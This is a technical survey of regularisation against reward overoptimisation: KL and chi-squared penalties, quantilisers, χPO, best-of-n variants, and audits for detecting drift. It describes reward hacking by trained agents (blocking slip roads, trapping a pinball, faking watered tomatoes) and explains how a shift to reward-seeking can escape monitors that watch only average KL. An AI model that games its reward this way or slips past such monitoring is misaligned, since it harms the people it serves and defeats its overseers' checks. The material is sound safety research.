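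When the researchers allowed longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty lines were about as frequent under the budget of 10 and more frequent under the budget of 20. The average KL per token had fallen, but the behaviour was no closer to normal. Developers who monitor only this average can miss a change in behaviour that adds a lot of KL when it starts and little afterwards.

This is good evidence that a generator can push an imitator into a simple pattern while incurring only a small KL penalty. It is weaker evidence for the theorem as a whole, because the theorem requires reward-seeking plans to be simple, and the experiment only showed this for silence, which is already simple. The conversation also contained no obviously new event, and the researchers used only one reference model and a few training runs.

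### Why total variation does worse

Cohen and colleagues also considered limiting total variation, the amount of probability that has moved. They found this less safe than limiting reverse KL, even with a perfect reference. Suppose trusted people never take a dangerous action, but a flawed scoring system gives it the highest score. With a total variation limit of 5%, a generator can take that action 5% of the time. Any finite limit on reverse KL from the trusted people's behavior would rule it out.

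Moving probability to an action nobody has ever taken increases total variation distance by the same amount as moving it to a familiar one. Under a limit on this distance, the generator therefore maximizes its expected score by moving as much probability as it can to the actions with the highest expected score. Cohen and colleagues prove that these are the only actions whose probability rises. If the score is wrong about which action is best, all the probability that moves goes to the wrong action.

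### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the permissive imitator with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator keeps the most plausible hypotheses about how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

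Suppose one hypothesis gives the actions "reply", "wait" and "delete the file" probabilities of 90%, 10% and 0%, and another gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. The pessimistic imitator uses 80%, 10% and 0%, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave the two hypotheses equal weight would delete the file 2.5% of the time.

If the imitator's remaining hypotheses include the true description of the people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. A generator's reverse KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its reverse KL from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. The true description is kept with high probability if it was among the imitator's initial hypotheses and the rule for dropping hypotheses is cautious enough.

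The imitator asks for help less often over time. In earlier work, Cohen and colleagues proved that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite. This still allows many requests. If the probability at step t were t^−0.4, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in the first million steps.

Nobody knows a practical way to build this imitator. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The method also limits what a system can achieve, because the system cannot do anything that people might never do.

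### How far the argument applies to current models

Language models rarely rule out any output, which is also the ideal imitator's most important property. Zucchet and Linderman's measurements of leaked probability support the general worry about permissive references, but they do not show how much of that probability goes to dangerous outputs.

The theorem on new situations is harder to apply. It assumes that the imitator assigns every possible program a weight based on its length. A network of fixed size cannot do this, and researchers have only informal arguments that training favours short programs in a similar way. A real model might give a switch to reward-seeking far less probability than the theorem requires, or far more if its training text contains many stories about machines that turn against people.

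A working planner would probably need much more than 30 bits of code, which raises the bound. With 1,000 bits (125 bytes), the bound on the total KL is 693, so the theorem would not guarantee that the switch fits within a budget of 20 for a short conversation. But for an agent that takes a million actions, a total of 693 adds less than 0.001 per action, which a developer watching the average would probably not notice. The argument is therefore more worrying for long-running agents than for chatbots that answer a few questions.

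The ask-for-help remedy is strongest when people never take the dangerous action. If they take it once in a billion times, a generator that takes it 1% of the time has a reverse KL of only about 0.15 from the people's behavior. With a KL budget of 10, the generator could take the action about half the time, even if the reference copied people perfectly.

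## Setting stricter limits: chi-squared penalties, caps and quantilisers

KL divergence lets rare outcomes through cheaply because it depends on the logarithm of the density ratio t = q(x)/p(x). A developer can limit the ratio itself instead. Suppose the generator makes no outcome more than c times as likely as the reference does. If outcome x causes harm H(x), which is never negative, then

average harm of the generator = Σ p(x) t(x) H(x) ≤ c Σ p(x) H(x) = c·h

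where h is the average harm of the reference. If one reference output in a million is dangerous, at most c generated outputs in a million are. The developer doesn't need to know which outputs those are, or how badly the score overrates them. But the bound is only as good as h. If the reference is an imitator that takes a dangerous action 1% of the time, a cap of 10 still allows the generator to take it 10% of the time.

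A limit on the chi-squared divergence is less strict than a cap, because it limits the average squared ratio instead of the largest ratio. The table compares three limits, chosen so that each allows an edge case up to 10% of the time if the reference produces it once in 10,000 samples. The other columns show what the same limits allow when the edge case is rarer.

| Limit | Reference: 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
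|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL of 0.60 | 10% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Chi-squared of 100 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Largest ratio of 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

If an edge case becomes 10,000 times rarer, its permitted share falls by just over half under KL, a hundredfold under chi-squared and 10,000-fold under the cap.

The post *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* places these limits in a single family. The Rényi divergence of order α is

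1/(α − 1) × log( average of t^(α−1) over samples from q )

As α approaches 1 this becomes reverse KL. At α = 2 it is log(1 + chi-squared), and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. (The alpha-divergences used earlier for training are closely related: at the same order, each rises whenever the other does.)

### How large the ratio can get

Suppose every score r lies between 0 and R. The reverse-KL solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z. Since no score is below 0, Z is at least 1, so this factor is at most exp(R/β).

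For chi-squared, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use half the divergence defined earlier, so the penalty is (β/2) Σ p(x)(t − 1)². At the optimum,

t = (r − λ)/β, or zero where this is negative

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If λ were below −β, every ratio would exceed 1 and the probabilities would sum to more than 1. So λ is at least −β, and the ratio is at most 1 + R/β.

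With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is about 22,000 and the chi-squared limit is 11. The same β doesn't represent the same strength under both penalties, so these numbers alone don't make chi-squared better. But the KL limit grows much faster as β shrinks. Halving β raises the KL limit to about 485 million and the chi-squared limit to 21.

Chi-squared also controls how much a flawed score can mislead the generator. If Δ(x) is the error in the score, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

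average of |Δ| over q ≤ √( (1 + chi-squared) × average of Δ² over p )

Developers can make the last factor small by training the reward model on outputs from the reference. The inequality is useless if that factor is infinite, as it is in the earlier example where the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². A cap still limits the average error in that example, to at most 20 if no ratio exceeds 100.

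### A one-line change to DPO

DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It uses β log t as an answer's score, where t is the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and fits those scores to people's choices. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces log t with t + log t and clips extreme differences in score. If β is 0.1 and t starts at 1, raising an answer's implied score by one point means making it about 22,000 times as likely under DPO, but only about 9 times as likely under χPO.

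The added t comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the log t comes from an ordinary reverse-KL penalty. χPO keeps the reverse-KL penalty because the chi-squared penalty alone can set probabilities to zero, in which case the formula linking scores to ratios no longer holds.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example that has four possible answers. The reference model gives a mediocre answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers about once in 2,000 samples, and otherwise gives a worthless one. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other nothing, and which is which has to be learned from 1,000 preference pairs. About one time in seven, the pairs contain neither rare answer, so the learner may guess wrongly. If it does, DPO's solution at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time. χPO gives it about 0.5% of the time and almost always gives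 the mediocre answer. Raising DPO's β to 0.1 cuts that 96% to 13%, but the paper has a more elaborate example in which no β works well for DPO.

The general guarantee compares χPO with any other generator g. With n preference pairs, χPO's average true score falls short of g's by at most an amount that scales roughly as √(C/n), where C is the average of g(x)/p(x) over samples from g. This average equals one plus the ordinary chi-squared divergence of g from p. So if the reference often produces what g produces, χPO needs little data to do nearly as well as g. DPO has no such guarantee, and its shortfall can depend on the generator the reference covers worst, among those DPO might have chosen.

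The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring an answer depends only on the difference in true scores
- the network can represent the ideal solution, and training finds the best fit to the data
- the implied scores stay within a fixed range
- the developer tunes β for the generator g in question; without tuning, √C becomes C.

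The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 7.4 for R = 1 but about 22,000 for R = 5. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer this kind of guarantee if preferences need not come from scores. For instance, people might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

χPO was tested on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with a baseline, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which it preferred the model's summary. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

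| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference is within the noise. A badly chosen β or too much training does far less damage with χPO. Some of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO adds a chi-squared term to the KL term at the same β. χPO still lost more than eight points between the first and fourth epochs at β = 0.05, so the guarantee did not entirely prevent overoptimisation.

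### Penalising the states an agent visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied how to limit drift in agents that make many choices, such as those that drive or give medicine. Each choice changes the situation the agent faces next, whereas a chatbot that answers one question makes only one choice.

Their reference is a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as a model of human driving. They call a score a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate other traffic. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But cars trained to maximise it learned to block the slip roads, so motorway traffic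 moved freely while drivers trying to join it waited indefinitely.

Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Their main theorem states that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared) )

where the chi-squared divergence compares the states and actions the two policies visit. The reason is that the standardised proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a leftover part that is uncorrelated with it. By Cauchy–Schwarz, changing the policy can raise the leftover's average by at most the square root of chi-squared. Any larger rise in the proxy must come from the true reward.

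With a correlation of r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a chi-squared of 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out reward hacking. A developer also has to estimate r, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

The theorem concerns visited states because small changes in action can add up. Suppose the base policy steps left or right with equal probability, and a new policy steps right 55% of the time. The reverse KL is only 0.005 per step. But after 10,000 steps, the new policy is on average 1,000 steps to the right of its starting point, ten standard deviations from the base policy's average position. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of diabetes treatment. The proxy rewarded saving money on insulin, and a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than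 the base policy took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that limits on action probabilities alone cannot, in general, guarantee anything about the true reward.

Nobody can calculate the distribution of visited states directly in a large environment, so they trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states from the base policy's and used its output to estimate the ratio. The next table gives the true reward in five environments. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The pandemic proxy ignored the political damage from lockdowns. The chatbot's "true" reward was a larger reward model. The gardening robot could score points by standing in a spot where all its tomatoes looked watered.

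| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
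| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

For glucose and the pandemic, penalising visited states instead of actions made a much bigger difference than switching from KL to chi-squared. Chi-squared clearly helped in gardening, but its lead for the chatbot is within the noise. The table has gaps because penalties on actions and on visited states are equivalent for a chatbot that answers once. In a further test that penalised states without actions, KL did slightly better than chi-squared on the pandemic (−10.24 against −10.68).

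These results are for the best penalty weight, which the researchers identified using the true reward. A developer who has only the proxy might choose a worse weight. Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared and state-based penalties worked over a wider range of weights, which makes this less of a problem.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits the ratio directly. The developer ranks the reference's outcomes by score, keeps the top fraction q of its probability, and samples from what is left. A 0.1-quantiliser therefore samples from the best-scoring tenth of what the reference would do. In this subsection, q is the fraction kept and Q(x) is the resulting distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea.

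Sampling from the top fraction multiplies each kept probability by 1/q and sets the others to zero. (An outcome on the boundary gets only part of the increase.) So Q(x) is never more than p(x)/q. If each outcome has a cost c(x) of zero or more, and C is the reference's average cost, then

Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(x) c(x) = C/q

A 0.1-quantiliser costs at most ten times as much on average as the reference, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most a hundred times.

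Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher average score for the same worst-case average cost when nothing is known about the costs except their average under the reference. A rule's worst case occurs when the outcome whose probability it raises by the largest factor, k, accounts for all of the reference's average cost, C. The rule's average cost is then kC, so the worst case depends only on k and C. Among rules that raise no outcome's probability by more than a factor of k, the highest average score comes from giving the best outcomes as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantiliser with q = 1/k does.

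MIRI contrasts a quantiliser with a satisficer, which accepts any plan that scores well enough. A satisficer might build a second AI that maximises the score, because that is an effective way to reach the threshold. A quantiliser would rarely do so if such plans were rare in its reference distribution.

A developer can build a simple quantiliser by drawing 1,000 samples, keeping the 100 best and choosing one of those at random. Best-of-n sampling also has a cap, because an outcome can be chosen only if it is among the n samples. This makes it at most n times as likely as in a single draw. The table applies these methods to the three-outcome example.

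| | Ordinary | Unusual but good | Harmful edge case | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.510 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 75.9% | 22.9% | 1.25% | 0.529 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.05 | 71.9% | 28.0% | 0.11% | 0.529 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.01 | 0 | 99.5% | 0.50% | 0.602 |
| Best-of-10 | 34.9% | 65.0% | 0.10% | 0.566 |
| 0.1-quantiliser | 0 | 99.9% | 0.10% | 0.600 |

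At the same average score, the chi-squared penalty gives the edge case less than a tenth of the share it gets under reverse KL. The stricter methods can also make the good unusual output the most common one, which reverse KL could not do at any β.

The example doesn't show which method is best in general, because its numbers favour the quantiliser. The two high-scoring outcomes together make up exactly a tenth of the reference, and the harmful one is very rare. If the labels "unusual but good" and "harmful" were swapped, the quantiliser would cause harm 99.9% of the time. Reverse KL at β = 0.05 would cause harm 19% of the time and produce the good outcome 57% of the time. The cost bound would still hold, but it would be almost useless because the reference itself would cause harm in one case out of ten.

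### Objections to quantilisers

The quantiliser's guarantee assumes that costs are never negative. Suppose half of the reference's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average cost is zero, yet a 0.5-quantiliser might choose only from the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only imitating the reference has any guarantee. If the hidden harms are limited but the hidden benefits are not, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has the best guarantee, not a quantiliser in between.

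Repeated choices also weaken the bound. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantiliser to each of ten decisions can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as the reference does. Quantilising once over complete plans keeps the cap at 10, but the best tenth of those plans may be only slightly better than an average plan, because the agent no longer selects at every step. MIRI notes that quantilisers do poorly in repeated games and in situations where the reference's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

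Carey tested quantilisers on three games with deliberately flawed proxies, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations per game. In one game, a simulated one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward and learned to fall over. In another, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Quantilisers beat the ordinary optimiser in all three games, but they beat plain imitation only in the robot game, where the clear gain came at q = 0.01.

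Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball, the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee. That guarantee applies to an exact quantiliser, but the ones tested were networks trained on the best-scoring demonstrations. The top tenth of 380 pinball games is only 38, so a shortage of examples may explain some of the gap. Training a quantiliser remains a problem for long tasks, where a program can't draw thousands of complete attempts and choose among them. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called this an open problem.

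### Best-of-n with a fixed cap

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, and a developer who raises it to find better answers also loosens the cap. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-n falls short of a good alternative. The bound has two main parts. The first shrinks roughly as C/n, where C again measures how well the reference covers that alternative. The second grows as ε√n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the reference's answers. If ε is 0.01, the second part is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 10,000. Even at the best n, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves order ε.

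They reach that rate by separating the number of samples from the strength of the penalty. Their method draws a set of answers to estimate λ in the chi-squared formula. It then draws new answers one at a time and accepts each with probability

(r − λ)/(R − λ), or zero if r is below λ

In the three-outcome example at β = 0.05, this procedure accepts 7% of ordinary outputs, 26% of good unusual ones and every edge case, so it needs about 11 draws on average. More samples bring the result closer to the chi-squared solution without loosening the penalty. The number of samples needed grows roughly with R/β, but for reverse KL it could grow with exp(R/β).

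On the GSM8K maths problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, but the chi-squared version did not show this decline. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the chi-squared version is too conservative, because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They add that it struggles to beat best-of-n when n is well tuned.

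Their alternative subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. It predicts poorly on answers unlike those, and its error is the penalty. They trained the network only on GSM8K answers. They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and drew up to 512 samples (n) per question. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, both in percent.

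| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model and familiarity | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. This supports favouring typical answers when the reward model's scores are poor. But some of the benefit may come from formatting. In an example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the familiarity penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required final line. The method also has no cap on the ratio, so an answer that is familiar in form but harmful in content could still be chosen.

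Other researchers have tried to limit the selection itself. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising a flawed score too far must reduce true quality, and gives a method for tuning n before that happens. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a softer rule on models that control robots. The program sampled from 75 candidate actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. The gain was modest, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of scoring error.

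### What a cap costs

A cap restrains useful rare outcomes as much as harmful ones. In Byrnes's hypothetical example of a difficult mathematical proof, later training raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 30%, a factor of 300. A generator capped at a factor of 11 could succeed at most 1.1% of the time.

The post on Rényi divergence gives an example in which the cap blocks something harmless. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't use the person's method. If the reference is the AI's attempt to imitate the person, it will rarely solve the puzzle, and neither will a quantiliser built on that reference. A looser penalty such as reverse KL would let the AI use its own method, but would also allow other things the person would almost never do.

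Designing molecules or proteins raises the same difficulty, since the aim is often a property that few known examples have. If one candidate in a million from the reference works, a generator with a cap of 11 produces at most 11 working candidates in a million. That could still cut the expected number of laboratory tests needed to find one from a million to about 91,000.

Repeated sampling with a reliable test can recover much of the success rate lost to the cap. At 1.1% per attempt, 300 attempts at the proof have a 96% chance of producing at least one success, which a proof checker can then select. But this makes a successful proof 960 times as likely as it was under the reference, so the cap of 11 no longer applies to what the user receives. The protection now comes from the checker, and if it is flawed, making 300 attempts also raises the chance that it accepts a wrong proof.

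## Checking whether a generator has drifted to the edge

Someone evaluating a finished generator may not know which divergence its builders used, or whether their code applied it correctly. They can still draw samples and compare them with the reference. Some of the tests below need only samples, while others need the probabilities that both models assign, or a separate assessment of quality.

### Precision and recall

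Precision is the share of generated outputs that could plausibly have come from the reference distribution, and recall is the share of reference outputs that could plausibly have come from the generator. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced the pair because a single score cannot distinguish a generator that makes bad images from one that leaves good ones out.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues describe a widely used version in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019). They pass each image through a network trained to classify images, which turns it into a list of numbers called features. Around each real image's features, they draw a sphere that reaches the third-nearest real neighbour. A generated image counts towards precision if its features fall inside any of these spheres. For recall, they draw the spheres around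 the generated images and count the real ones inside. They use 50,000 real images and 50,000 generated ones.

As a simple case, suppose the real examples are −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4, and each sphere's radius is the distance to the nearest neighbour instead of the third-nearest. That distance is 1 for every example, so the spheres cover −5 to −1 and 1 to 5.

| Generator | Samples | Precision | Recall |
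|---|---|---|---|
| Mode-seeking | 2, 2.4, 2.8, 3.2, 3.6, 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Mass-covering | −6, −3, −0.5, 0.5, 3, 6 | 33% | 100% |
| Pushed to the edge | 4, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 5 | 100% | 17% |

Precision depends only on whether an output lies inside the spheres around real examples, not on how close it is to the middle of the distribution. High precision with low recall can therefore mean that a generator produces only the most ordinary examples, as it does under truncation, or that strong guidance has pushed its outputs to the far side of a class.

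Researchers have measured this pattern in several recent systems. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 against a reward more than doubled the reward, while recall, measured against the original model's images, fell from 1.00 to between 0.22 and 0.29. *ELROND* (2026) found low recall in a distilled version of the image model SDXL. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) found that instruction-tuned language models had higher precision and lower recall than the pretrained originals. Recall differs from variety because it counts only variety that the reference also has. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) found that raising the temperature often lowers recall.

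These scores are better for comparing generators than for deciding whether one is acceptable. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) compared six guided image models, and the highest precision was only 0.24. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran six pairs of such measures through simple checks with known answers, and every measure failed many of the checks. On one measure, a score of about 0.5 was the best possible in 64 dimensions but a sign of bad data in fewer dimensions. They concluded that no current measure can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

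Every measure missed a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, a failure that matters particularly for safety. Suppose the features are 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Two ordinary examples are then about √2000, or 44.7, apart. Shifting one feature by five standard deviations, which would be obvious on its own, increases that distance only to 45.0.

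Unusual real examples also distort the result. If the small dataset above included a stray 10, the sphere around it would stretch from 4 to 16. The mass-covering generator's sample at 6 would count as realistic, raising its precision from 33% to 50%. For this reason, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues discard the half of the spheres with the largest radii when they score individual images. Because precision is an average, a harmful output that appears once in 1,000 samples can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

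### Likelihood and typicality

If the reference is a model that provides probabilities, an auditor can check the probability it assigns to each generated output. A very low probability is a warning sign of drift, but a high one does not rule it out.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, an image model, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured its negative log-probability on new images in bits per pixel value. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.46 bits. Photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, scored only 2.39, meaning the model assigned them a higher probability. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of model also assigned higher probability to the house numbers.

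But a model trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't generate house numbers. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that the house numbers resemble the run of 100 heads from the biased coin, which is more probable than any typical sequence. They therefore treat outputs that are too probable as suspicious too. Their test averages the negative log-probability over a batch of outputs and checks whether this average is close to the model's entropy, which they estimate from the training data. They set the tolerance by drawing many batches of held-out real data, so that only about 1% of real batches should fail.

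In the two-peak example, with bell curves centred on −3 and 3, samples from the reference have an average negative log-probability of 2.11. The three sets of samples in the table average 1.85, 4.14 and 2.80. The mode-seeking generator's samples are too probable under the reference and those from the generator pushed to the edge are too improbable, so the direction of the error separates two generators that both had perfect precision.

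With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. It did much worse with another model trained on pictures of clothes, rejecting only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters, which had almost the same likelihoods as the clothes.

Nalisnick and colleagues show that, because of how it works, the test can miss a generator whose typical set lies inside the reference's. Suppose a generator imitating the biased coin always produces 60 heads followed by 40 tails. The negative log-probability of that sequence equals the coin's entropy exactly, so the generator passes with any batch size, although it has lost all variety, which measuring recall would reveal.

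Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) question the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They show that a better model of familiar data can be worse at recognising unfamiliar data. In their example, familiar values come from N(0, 1) and unfamiliar ones from N(2, 1). Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −1.5 and 1.5 are equally odd, though 1.5 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. A very inaccurate model centred far to the left ranks larger values as odder, which is the best possible ranking here. They add that typicality can be defined in several ways, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

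Detection has nevertheless improved. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) compared methods on 12 pairs of image datasets. They report the chance that an unfamiliar image receives a higher suspicion score than a familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. The typicality test averaged 0.70, the likelihood of a diffusion model 0.58, and their own method 0.90. But with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, their method scored only 0.66 against the similar CIFAR-10 and 0.54 against celebrity faces.

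Javid and colleagues' method combines two signals. The first is how accurately a diffusion model restores noisy images, which should be higher for familiar images than for foreign ones. They prove that this can reverse when the familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and the foreign data lie halfway between them. Under heavy noise, the best estimate averages points on both sheets and so falls near the middle, which makes the model more accurate at restoring the foreign examples. The hybrids a mass-covering generator invents may lie in such a gap. The second signal, how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input, is meant to catch these cases.

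Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when bad outputs are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones. If ten outputs in 10,000 are bad, it flags about 1,008 outputs, and about nine of those are bad.

### The distribution of density ratios

When both models provide probabilities, an auditor can draw outputs from the generator q and calculate log(q(x)/p(x)) for each. The average estimates the reverse KL. The largest values are more useful for finding edge cases, because the average hides them.

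Suppose one generated output in 1,000 is of a kind that the reference produces once in ten million samples. Training has made it 10,000 times likelier. By the approximation that Kwa and colleagues use for moving probability onto a rare output, this adds

0.001 × log 10,000 ≈ 0.009

to the reverse KL. An auditor who saw only the average would probably conclude that nothing had changed. The largest log ratio, 9.2, makes the change obvious. So does the average of the ratio itself (one plus the chi-squared divergence), which rises from 1 to about 11.

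The auditor has to draw enough samples to catch rare outputs. If one output in 1,000 has a ratio above 10,000, then 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including such an output, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. If 3,000 samples include none, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than one output in 1,000 has such a ratio. The largest ratio observed gives little information about outputs rarer than that.

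The ratios can also show which penalty the training program applied. At the reverse-KL optimum, an output's log ratio is r/β minus a constant, so plotting it against the score gives a straight line with slope 1/β. At the forward-KL optimum, p/q falls linearly as the score rises. Real training rarely reaches either optimum, so points off the line don't prove a mistake.

A large ratio can be harmless. As with truncation, small changes at each token can make a long, harmless text far more likely. A model that has converged on one polite phrase will also have a large ratio for it, so someone has to read the outputs at the top of the list.

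Small ratios don't guarantee safety either, because a generator can make a dangerous action common without a large ratio if the reference is a permissive imitator. Samples from the generator also can't show what it has stopped doing. To find that, the auditor should also sample from the reference and calculate log(p(x)/q(x)), whose average is the forward KL. This would detect the assistant that no longer asks for help, because 5% of the reference's samples would have very large values.

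### A judge that training did not use

A fourth test compares the proxy's scores with those of a better but more expensive judge, such as a panel of people or a larger model. The auditor saves several versions of the generator during training, draws outputs from each, and has both the proxy and the judge score them. Overoptimisation appears as a gap between the two sets of scores when they are plotted over training. Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model as the better judge.

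To illustrate such a comparison with the three-outcome example, suppose the judge, like the proxy, scores the ordinary output 0.5 and the good unusual one 0.6, but correctly scores the harmful edge case 0. The table uses the exact reverse-KL solutions.

| β | Reverse KL | Proxy score | Judge's score | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.01% |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.523 | 0.517 | 0.6% |
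| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.529 | 0.517 | 1.3% |
| 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.573 | 0.485 | 8.8% |
| 0.05 | 4.77 | 0.806 | 0.232 | 57.3% |

An auditor who looks only at the judge's average score will notice drift late, even if the judge is perfect. At β = 0.10 the average score still equals its peak to three decimal places, although the edge case is already 125 times as common as in the reference. The auditor can find the edge case sooner by sending the judge the outputs with the largest density ratios and highest proxy scores, as well as a random sample.

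Small studies also miss gradual declines. In *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025), five people each compared 50 pairs of images to check whether automatic scores matched human judgement. They preferred the generated image to the real one in 39.2% of pairs, with a reported uncertainty of 4.4 percentage points. To detect a two-point fall between two versions of a generator, an auditor would need around 5,000 comparisons per version.

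The judge must also make different mistakes from the proxy. If both were built from the same human ratings, they may share a bias towards long answers. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about guided images, where an apparent gain in accuracy may depend on which classifier measures it. Developers who repeatedly choose the version a judge scores highest are optimising against that judge, so it is no longer independent and they need another for the final check.

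### How heavy the score's tail is

The last test measures how quickly very high proxy scores become rare, because a KL limit protects much less against a score with heavy-tailed errors.

Kwa and colleagues scored thousands of texts and used two standard tools to check for heavy tails. A probability plot compares the sorted scores with those expected from a bell curve or an exponential distribution. If the largest scores move further and further from the exponential line, the tail may be heavy. The Hill estimator divides each of the k largest scores by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of the results. If the chance of a score exceeding t falls as 1/t^a, this average should be close to 1/a.

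Suppose the four largest scores are 300, 165, 130 and 110, and the fifth is 100. The average is

(log 3 + log 1.65 + log 1.3 + log 1.1) / 4 ≈ 0.49

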